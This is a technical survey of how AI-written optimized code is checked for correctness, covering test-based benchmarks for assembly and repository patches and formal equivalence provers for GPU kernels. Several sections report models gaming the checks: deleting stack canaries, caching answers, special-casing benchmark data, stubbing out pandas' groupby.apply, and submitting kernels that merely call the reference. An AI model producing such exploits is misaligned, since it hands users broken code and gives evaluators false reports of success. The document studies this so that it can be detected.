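In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave language models whole C programs with gcc's fully optimized assembly, the readable form of machine code, and asked them to write faster assembly. The programs come from programming contests and average about 130 lines of assembly, including loops. Existing equivalence checkers for assembly can't handle such complex control flow, so Wei and colleagues checked the rewrites only with tests.

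Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward equal to the speedup if a program passed every test and zero otherwise. On 200 new programs, the share that passed rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup over gcc rose from 1.10 to 1.46. The researchers neither proved nor refuted the correctness of any program that passed, so the share of passing programs that are wrong is unknown.

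Each program has about nine tests. Even if the test inputs were random, a program that passed all nine could still fail on up to 28% of inputs, at 95% confidence. Wei and colleagues point out that the tests run 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches on average, but running a line once doesn't show that it works for other values.

Exact output comparison also misses the removal of safety checks. GCC can add a *stack canary*, a value that the program stores in memory and checks before a function returns. If an overlong input has overwritten the value, the program stops. Claude Opus 4 removed this protection in roughly a quarter of the programs the researchers analyzed. Removing it can change the output only on inputs that cause an overflow.

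The researchers picked the fastest correct version from eight attempts, which favors programs that skip such checks. An engineer who doesn't need the protection can turn it off in gcc, and code compiled that way would be a fairer baseline for these programs.

### Which tests decide for a repository

A *repository* holds a project's complete source code. In repository benchmarks, a model edits a large project, such as the Python libraries NumPy and pandas, to make a slow task faster. The set of edits is a *patch*. Three benchmarks from 2025 use different tests to decide whether a patch is correct.

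*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents 102 tasks with tests written by a language model. Each test runs a realistic workload, times it and compares the result with a stored reference. The comparison can be very limited. In the paper's example, NumPy replaces words in the lines of a book and in 1,000 random strings, but the test checks only the shape of the result and its first five strings, so a patch that garbled every later string would pass.

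*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the projects' own unit tests, which are short tests of individual functions. Each of the 140 tasks uses only the tests that a human expert's patch made faster, about eight on average. Running all of a project's tests can take too long. The xarray library, for example, has more than 220,000 tests, which can take over an hour to run.

The researchers don't show the tests to the model, because if it saw them it could delete every feature the tests don't use. The researchers call such deletion "functional pruning". Hiding the tests makes deliberate pruning harder, but the model could still accidentally remove a feature that the eight tests don't check.

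*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tests much more broadly. Its 498 tasks average 54,000 relevant unit tests each, and a separate workload measures speed. The share of patches that failed the unit tests ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45% for GPT-5 mini. The paper doesn't estimate how many errors the tests missed.

The benchmark selects tests that exercise the code the human expert changed, but models often change other code. More than 68% of the experts' speedup came from functions that the model never edited, so the selected tests may not cover the model's changes well.

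*PerfAgent* (2026), a system for optimizing repositories, instead selects the tests affected by the model's changes and runs them after each round. On a smaller version of SWE-fficiency, it ran 47–98% fewer tests than the full suite. The paper says the selection misses no correctness errors, but that can be true only of errors the full suite would catch.

### Shortcuts in repository patches

Some of GSO's early tests appeared to call a function repeatedly with the same arguments, so models stored the answer and returned it on later calls. The developers removed these hints of repetition and moved the repeated runs outside the test script. Such caching mainly inflates measured speed, because a stored answer is still correct if nothing the function depends on has changed.

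Ma and colleagues also had to block caching between timing runs. They found that models often wrote special code for the benchmark's exact data. One agent changed the pandas function groupby.apply, which should apply a calculation to each group of rows, so that it returned the table unchanged. Another replaced NumPy's arange function throughout a module. They report that such changes passed the speed workload but broke other code. They don't say how often this happened or whether the unit tests caught it.

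In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 judge several times whether each GSO patch was an exploit, and took the majority verdict. On average, 30% of attempts were exploits, and 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. Only 1–5% also met GSO's speed requirement of 95% of the expert's speedup.

The share of exploits among accepted patches must be higher than 18%, since some attempts failed the tests. The researchers tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, but they don't report its error rate.

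These rates also include problems other than wrong outputs. In one example from Shetty and Jain, GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function for fp16 inputs with a table of all 65,536 possible values. The table gives the right numbers, but np.exp is no longer a standard NumPy function object, so programs that use those objects' other features can fail.

A patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 returns wrong data. Hugging Face's Datasets library selects table rows by number, and it is about 100 times as fast when the numbers are consecutive. To detect this, the expert's patch checks every number, while Claude's checks only the first, middle and last. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, Claude's version returns rows 0 to 4, with row 3 in place of row 7.

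The tests used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers. A random ordering of 1,000 rows would trigger the error only about one time in a billion. But a user who swaps two rows in an otherwise ordered list will almost always trigger it.

A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a data-validation library, by deleting the code that registers newly created classes. Python needs this registration to save objects of those classes to a file, which is called *pickling*. After the patch, pickling raised an error, but GSO's tests did not cover pickling.

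### How many passing patches are wrong

Research on bug fixing gives some idea of how much repository tests miss. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. When the auditors ran all the available developer tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They also generated tests to compare each patch with the developer's fix, and these flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the developer tests had not caught.

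The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct. A bug report may not specify what should happen on every input, and the developer's fix may include incidental changes.

Optimization has a clearer standard of correctness, because the original program produces the expected output for any input. A tester can run both programs on as many generated inputs as time allows and compare the results. People still have to decide which behavior the optimized program must preserve, such as whether it must keep the original's stack canaries.

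A tester can also look for gaps in the tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a system that makes small changes to a correct fix and keeps those that alter its behavior but still pass every test. The system uses these changes to find behavior that needs new tests. In the paper's example, the tests check a function called escape but never run urlize, which processes web addresses and also needed fixing. Du and colleagues similarly used planted faults to measure KernelBench's check.

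### Comparison with GPU kernels

Exact comparison makes CPU tests stricter than GPU tests on the inputs tested, but it can't catch errors in untested inputs or features. For short pieces of code, proofs can cover some of these untested cases.

| Code | What the tests compare | What they usually miss | Proof available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Tensors, within a tolerance | Other values and sizes, small errors, lower precision, rare races | For some kernels |
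| Short machine code without loops | Output bits | Rare combinations of inputs | Often |
| Vectorized loops | Output arrays | Short or overlapping arrays | For about half, with assumptions |
| Contest programs in assembly | Program output | Untested inputs, removed safety checks | Not with the checkers Wei and colleagues considered |
| Whole repositories | Results of selected functions, sometimes only in part | Untested features, unusual inputs | None in these benchmarks |

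## Proving that a kernel equals its reference on every input

A proof of equivalence covers every permitted input, including those nobody would think to test. Someone must first define mathematically what each instruction in both programs does, which inputs are permitted, and when two outputs count as equal.

### From code to a formula

Suppose the reference adds four numbers from left to right:

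y = ((a + b) + c) + d

The kernel stores the same numbers in an array x and splits the work between two threads, t = 0 and t = 1, which share an array called buf:

```
buf[t] = x[2*t] + x[2*t + 1];
barrier();
if (t == 0) y = buf[0] + buf[1];
```

*Symbolic execution* runs this code with letters in place of numbers. Thread 0 stores a + b and thread 1 stores c + d. After the barrier, thread 0 writes

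y = (a + b) + (c + d)

The checker subtracts one formula from the other and expands the result. Every term cancels, so the programs agree for all real numbers a, b, c and d.

If thread 1 read c twice by mistake, the difference would be d − c, so c = 0, d = 1 would be a counterexample. If the barrier were missing, thread 0 could read buf[1] before thread 1 wrote it. A checker finds this fault by recording which threads read and write each location between barriers.

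Whether the kernel equals the reference also depends on the definition of equality. The two programs are equal over the real numbers but not in floating point. In fp32, if a = 16,777,216, b = 0 and c = d = 1, the reference adds the ones separately, loses both to rounding and returns 16,777,216. The kernel adds the ones together first and returns 16,777,218.

### Volta

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) apply this method to full-sized kernels in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*. Their tool, Volta, reads PTX, the assembly-like code that NVIDIA's compiler produces. It runs each thread in turn until that thread reaches a barrier. One order is enough because, if there is no race, every order of execution leads to the same formula. The researchers checked this lemma in the proof assistant Agda.

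The paper's example is softmax. For two inputs, the first output of the plain version is e^a / (e^a + e^b). FlashAttention's version subtracts the larger input, M, from both:

e^(a−M) / (e^(a−M) + e^(b−M))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M gives the plain formula for any M. The researchers prove that a procedure can always decide whether a sum of terms, each a polynomial times the exponential of a polynomial, is zero everywhere, and many comparisons of this kind reduce to that question.

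Volta is *sound*, meaning that any two kernels it proves equivalent give the same results over the real numbers. It is also *complete* for one class of kernels, meaning that it can prove every equivalent pair in that class. For kernels in this class, the number of threads, the tensor sizes, the memory addresses and the outcome of every branch are known before the data arrive. Sorting is outside the class because each step depends on comparisons between values. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey of 2,770 GPU programs, 59.5% of which had memory accesses that didn't depend on the data.

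Volta checked the formulas for each benchmark, including convolutions, matrix products and attention, in under three minutes. But the evaluation compared only the first thread block of each kernel. That block is usually full, so the comparison would miss a wrong mask that affects only the last block. The reference also has to be a GPU kernel that divides its work among the same number of blocks as the kernel being checked.

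### LARK

*LARK* compares a kernel directly with a PyTorch module and has language models write the proof in Lean. Lean checks every step, so a model's mistake can make a proof fail but can't produce a false theorem.

Under the theorem, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the reference's output in the output tensor for every permitted input and every starting state of the GPU's memory that holds that input in the right place. An empty kernel that relies on a leftover answer can't meet this requirement, because the output memory could start with anything in it.

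People define the GPU model and the meaning of each instruction once per programming language. The developers compared these definitions with real hardware on random operands, and found that they had defined one instruction as eˣ when it computes 2ˣ. For each kernel, the system then works in four steps:

1. A fixed translator turns the code into data that Lean can reason about. The translator must be able to turn the data back into the original text, byte for byte.
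2. Lean checks a proof that no two threads conflict between barriers.
3. A model groups the individual instructions into loops and larger segments, and proves that the grouped version does the same thing.
4. A model proves that the segments together compute the PyTorch operation.

The developers generated one kernel for each of 12 single operations and had four models try to prove that each kernel equals its reference on every input. The strongest of the four, GLM 5.3, proved 10 of 12 in PTX, 10 in AMD's HIP and 9 in CUDA. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved only the three activation functions. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five fused operations, including FlashAttention, while GLM 5.3 proved one.

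Every failure on PTX and CUDA happened because the system ran out of attempts or money before completing a proof, not because the kernel was wrong. The system also rejected all 42 faulty versions of proved kernels that the developers made to test whether it catches bad code.

*LARK* also verified nine of ten kernels from libraries such as vLLM and FlashInfer. The tenth, the llm.c softmax kernel, has a harmless race, and a version with one line rewritten passed. But the verified versions of eight of the nine kernels differ in meaning from the published code. For example, the developers removed a vLLM matrix kernel's step for unpacking 4-bit weights, so the theorem doesn't cover that step.

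The guarantee has other gaps. Memory in the model is unlimited, so a kernel that writes correct results and then keeps writing past the end of its output could still receive a certificate. Integers in the model never overflow, so the guarantee doesn't cover 32-bit indexing errors in very large tensors.

### DIRIGO: one output for every input

Proving the whole output at once can be too slow. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) proposes checking one output number at a time. Its tool, DIRIGO, checks whether the kernel and the reference give the same value at one output position for every input, whereas a test compares all the output numbers for one input. This approach assumes that a coding mistake usually affects most output positions, even if only rare inputs reveal it.

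One KernelBench task takes the minimum across channels, sums 64 of these minimums, applies GELU and adds a bias. An AI-written kernel ended a loop one step early and summed only 32. With m₁ to m₆₄ as the minimums, the reference and the kernel compute

GELU(m₁ + … + m₆₄) + bias

GELU(m₁ + … + m₃₂) + bias

On the benchmark's random inputs, both sums are so negative that GELU returns almost zero. The error would exceed the tolerance of 0.01 only if the shorter sum rose above about −2.7. In 400,000 sampled outputs, that sum never exceeded −3.7, and the largest error was 0.0005. A solver can choose any inputs, so it can expose the error by looking for ones that make the sum larger.

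DIRIGO first records the PyTorch operations and GPU kernels that each program runs. It executes the kernels symbolically, with the thread number as a variable, so one run can stand for thousands of threads. It then works backward from a chosen output position to the inputs that affect it. Because the position is fixed, the addresses and loop limits become constants, leaving a formula simple enough for the solver Z3.

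Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, all of them for tasks with short sequences of operations and all marked correct by tests:

| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 |
| No difference at the positions checked | 3,341 |
| Out of time | 1,175 |
| Unsupported | 1,872 |

The 600 faulty kernels are 8.6% of the total, or 15% of those that DIRIGO could judge. Of the 600, 374 break CUDA's rules, such as by having a race or an out-of-bounds access, and may still return the right numbers on a particular GPU. The other 226 compute the wrong function, and DIRIGO confirmed each by running the kernel and its reference on a counterexample. These 226 are 5.7% of the kernels it could judge, close to the 4.1% of KernelBench-accepted kernels that gave wrong outputs in Li and colleagues' audit. The archive contains many near-duplicates, and 135 of the 226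 come from just three tasks.

DIRIGO found 97.3% of the 600 bugs within two minutes. The first position it checked revealed 218 of the 226 wrong computations. This suggests that bugs affect most of the output, but the sample is biased, since DIRIGO would usually miss a fault at one position in a million too. To improve its chances of finding faults, it starts with positions at the edges of blocks and tensors, and with those that each branch of the code writes. Two of the faults it found affected only about 0.3% and 0.1% of positions.

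A proof at one position holds for every real-valued input at the tested size, but only at that position. A kernel could enter the "no difference" group after only five positions had been checked. DIRIGO proved every position for 1,646 kernels. The researchers estimate that 58% of the kernels without a known bug would each take under an hour to prove in full on 40 processor threads, and that the slowest would take about seven years.

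DIRIGO can handle programs that mix PyTorch operations with custom kernels and fuse several steps into one. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that Volta could check only about 242 of the 6,988 kernels, even if someone extended it to accept PyTorch operations as references.

### What equality over the real numbers accepts

Volta, LARK and DIRIGO all treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. They can therefore accept kernels that reorder additions, but they miss any error caused by rounding.

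In *LARK*'s model, an fp16 number can hold any real value exactly, so converting an fp32 input to fp16 changes nothing. TF32 matrix products and approximate exponentials are also exact in the model. A kernel with an undeclared precision downgrade can therefore receive the same certificate as one that computes in full fp32. Similarly, the one-pass variance formula equals the two-pass formula over the reals, although it fails in floating point when the mean is large. Mirage's random tests in finite fields also miss floating-point rounding errors.

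Even the two softmax programs in Volta's example can return different results for ordinary numbers. If both inputs are 100, the plain version computes e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for fp32 and becomes infinity. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. The FlashAttention version first subtracts 100 from each input and returns the correct answer, 0.5.

Tests can detect some of these differences. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, ran five generated Triton matrix kernels that failed KernelBench's check at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but passed at 10⁻³. Triton had used TF32 by default. All five passed at 10⁻⁴ when the researchers requested full fp32 arithmetic and changed nothing else. A proof over the reals would not distinguish the two versions.

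### Requiring the same bits

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) prove that a CUDA kernel and its PyTorch reference return the same fp32 numbers on every input. Fixed translators turn both programs into Lean. An automatic solver then tries to prove them equal, and if the solver fails, a language model attempts the proof. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that the threads don't conflict or access invalid memory.

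Lean has no exact description of how a GPU rounds an exponential, so the system treats the exponential as an unknown function. A sigmoid kernel that computes 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) passes because the reference also applies that function to −x and then does the same arithmetic. A kernel that computes eˣ/(1 + eˣ) doesn't pass, and it shouldn't in fp32, where that formula returns NaN if x is 100.

Browne and colleagues chose 30 KernelBench tasks that their translators could handle and allowed up to five rounds for each:

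| Tasks proved, out of 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same output as the reference | 18 | 30 |
| Safe memory access and no races | 23 | 23 |
| Both, for the same kernel | 11 | 22 |

The translator turns the parallel kernel into a sequential program, which is valid only if the kernel has no races. On eight tasks, Opus 5 didn't get both proofs for any single kernel, so the results on those tasks don't establish that the parallel code is correct.

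The system rejected several kernels for differences that proofs over the reals don't capture and random tests rarely trigger. One ReLU kernel returned −0 for an input of −0, where the reference returns +0. The sign of a zero affects a program's results only in unusual operations, such as dividing by it. A softmax kernel used CUDA's maximum function, which drops a NaN that the reference would keep. An ELU kernel called a fast approximate exponential, which is less precise than the standard one even on ordinary inputs.

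The system also rejected a correct ReLU kernel because the automatic proof couldn't show that it was equivalent to the reference, so, as with *LARK*, the lack of a proof isn't evidence that a kernel is wrong.

A bigger limitation is that bitwise equality fixes the order of additions. The Lean reference for a matrix product specifies an order, and a kernel that splits the sum among threads usually won't match it. The researchers say they weren't trying to produce fast kernels, which often reorder sums.

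PyTorch itself may not follow the Lean order. Martínez and Sorensen wrote a simple matrix-vector kernel that adds its products from left to right, and its largest difference from PyTorch was 53.5. Their statement that the correct outputs were "of order one" is probably a mistake, because each output is a sum of 2²⁰ products and would be about 262,000 if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. A difference of 53.5 would then be about 0.02% of the output, or twice KernelBench's tolerance. When they used a method that keeps track of the digits lost to rounding, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

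The theorem is also about the source code, but the GPU runs compiled code. By default, NVIDIA's compiler can merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, which can change the last digit of the result.

### Kuiper: writing kernels with their proofs

The systems described so far start with a finished kernel. Martínez and Sorensen instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which the programmer states what the code should compute and supplies the proof steps. A verifier checks these steps before Kuiper translates the program into CUDA. The models produced kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, and every kernel also passes the benchmark's own tests.

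Kuiper uses two notions of equality. For simple operations such as ReLU and maximums, the theorem requires the exact floating-point result. The paper's main text reports 14 tasks with such a theorem, but its appendix marks 22. For matrix products, softmax and other operations with long sums, the theorem establishes only that the output approximates the correct real number. It gives no error bound, so it permits reordered additions but can't guarantee a particular accuracy.

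An earlier system, ProofWright, annotated finished CUDA kernels. It proved 74% of kernels for the same tasks free of races and memory errors, but only 14% equal to their references. Kuiper's coverage is better partly because one proof can cover many sizes, data types and memory layouts, and kernels can share verified parts. The mean squared error kernel, for example, applies a verified function to each pair of numbers, adds the results with a verified sum, and divides by the count.

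Once the shared parts existed, each new kernel took about 60 to 150 lines. Building those parts was most of the work, and a person guided the design and reviewed every kernel. The review was necessary because a valid proof doesn't help if it proves the wrong statement. Early in the project, the models also submitted programs that just called the PyTorch reference. Some proofs about which parts of the GPU can access a resource are still missing, and the kernels aren't yet as fast as hand-tuned CUDA.

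### Proving a limit on the error

An intermediate approach is to prove that the kernel's floating-point output is always within a stated distance of the exact answer. If the kernel has already been proved equal to its reference over the real numbers, only its rounding error remains to be bounded.

In the four-number example, each number is rounded at most three times in the reference and at most twice in the kernel. If u is the unit roundoff and S = |a| + |b| + |c| + |d|, the reference is off by at most about 3uS and the kernel by at most about 2uS, so the two outputs differ by at most about 5uS. For fp32 inputs between 0 and 1, the difference is at most about 0.0000012. For the inputs that gave 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, the limit is about 5, and the actual difference was 2.

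This limit permits reordered sums but not a large loss of precision. If the kernel first converted its inputs to fp16, each could be off by a factor of 2⁻¹¹, and the provable limit on the kernel's error would be about 4,000 times as large. This table compares the three notions of equality, assuming that the inputs contain no infinities or NaNs:

| Kernel | Equal over the reals | Identical fp32 output | Within a tight error limit |
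|---|---|---|---|
| Adds in a different order | Yes | No | Usually |
| Rounds its inputs to fp16 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the one-pass variance formula | Yes | No | Only if the mean isn't large compared with the spread |
| Computes softmax without subtracting the maximum | Yes | No | Only if the inputs aren't too large |
| Returns its input unchanged instead of applying ReLU | No | No | No |

The error limits become less useful for long calculations, because a proof that covers every input has to allow for the worst case. In KernelBench's matrix product with sums of 131,072 terms, a single running total in fp32 has a worst-case error of about 0.8% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, or 80 times the current tolerance. Adding the terms in pairs makes the limit much tighter. For a single running total in fp16, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

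Cancellation causes a further problem because the error limit is relative to S, while the result itself may be close to zero. The theorem then has to restrict the inputs or allow a large relative error. For example, a theorem for the one-pass variance formula would have to limit the ratio of the mean to the spread.

None of these systems proves such limits for GPU kernels. *LARK* leaves rounding to tests, and Martínez and Sorensen describe error limits as future research. The numoracle tool from *Beyond atol and rtol* calculates an allowance for each output it tests but doesn't prove that the kernel stays within its allowance on other inputs.

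### Cost, coverage and the role of tests

Each system has a different kind of cost:

| System | What it compares with | Equality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Another GPU kernel | Real numbers | Under 3 minutes per benchmark |
| *LARK* | A PyTorch module | Real numbers | About $73 per proved single operation with GLM 5.3 |
| Browne and colleagues | A PyTorch module | fp32 bits | About 9 hours for 30 tasks with Opus 5 |
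| Kuiper | A written specification | Exact or approximate | A shared library of proofs and human review |
| DIRIGO | A PyTorch program | Real numbers | Minutes to find most bugs, up to years for a full proof |

The work of proving equivalence may be acceptable for a kernel that will run billions of times, but it is a lot to repeat for every candidate in a search that tries hundreds. A search could test every candidate and prove only the winner correct, much as STOKE does for short CPU programs.

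Volta, *LARK* and DIRIGO also prove that a kernel matches its reference for one set of tensor sizes at a time, so a proof for 64 channels doesn't cover 128. Kuiper can prove it for any size.

Many fast kernels still can't be proved equal to their references. *LARK* doesn't support atomic additions, bf16, 8-bit numbers or the asynchronous instructions that NVIDIA's fastest H100 matrix code uses. Its verified PTX kernels were still 2.6 times as fast as compiled PyTorch on average, but the tensors were small enough that every kernel finished in about 11 microseconds or less. DIRIGO couldn't process 27% of its kernels, some because they use instructions it doesn't support yet.

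Proofs also depend on facts that only tests have checked. *LARK* uses random inputs to confirm that the Lean version of each reference matches PyTorch. A mistake in the Lean version could make the system prove the wrong statement, although people can review one reference more easily than every kernel written for it.

Tests run the compiled program on a chip, so they can expose problems that a mathematical model leaves out. Wafer's softmax kernel, for instance, exceeded the chip's shared memory limit, which *LARK*'s model doesn't include. Tests can also catch errors in NaN handling, which *LARK*'s theorem doesn't cover, and output buffers that a program reuses between calls.

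A proof over the real numbers rules out wrong indices and missing terms at the proved size. Kimi K2.6's hinge-loss kernel would fail such a proof however small its error was. Once a kernel passes, testers can concentrate on rounding, using an fp64 reference and inputs that cause overflow or cancellation.
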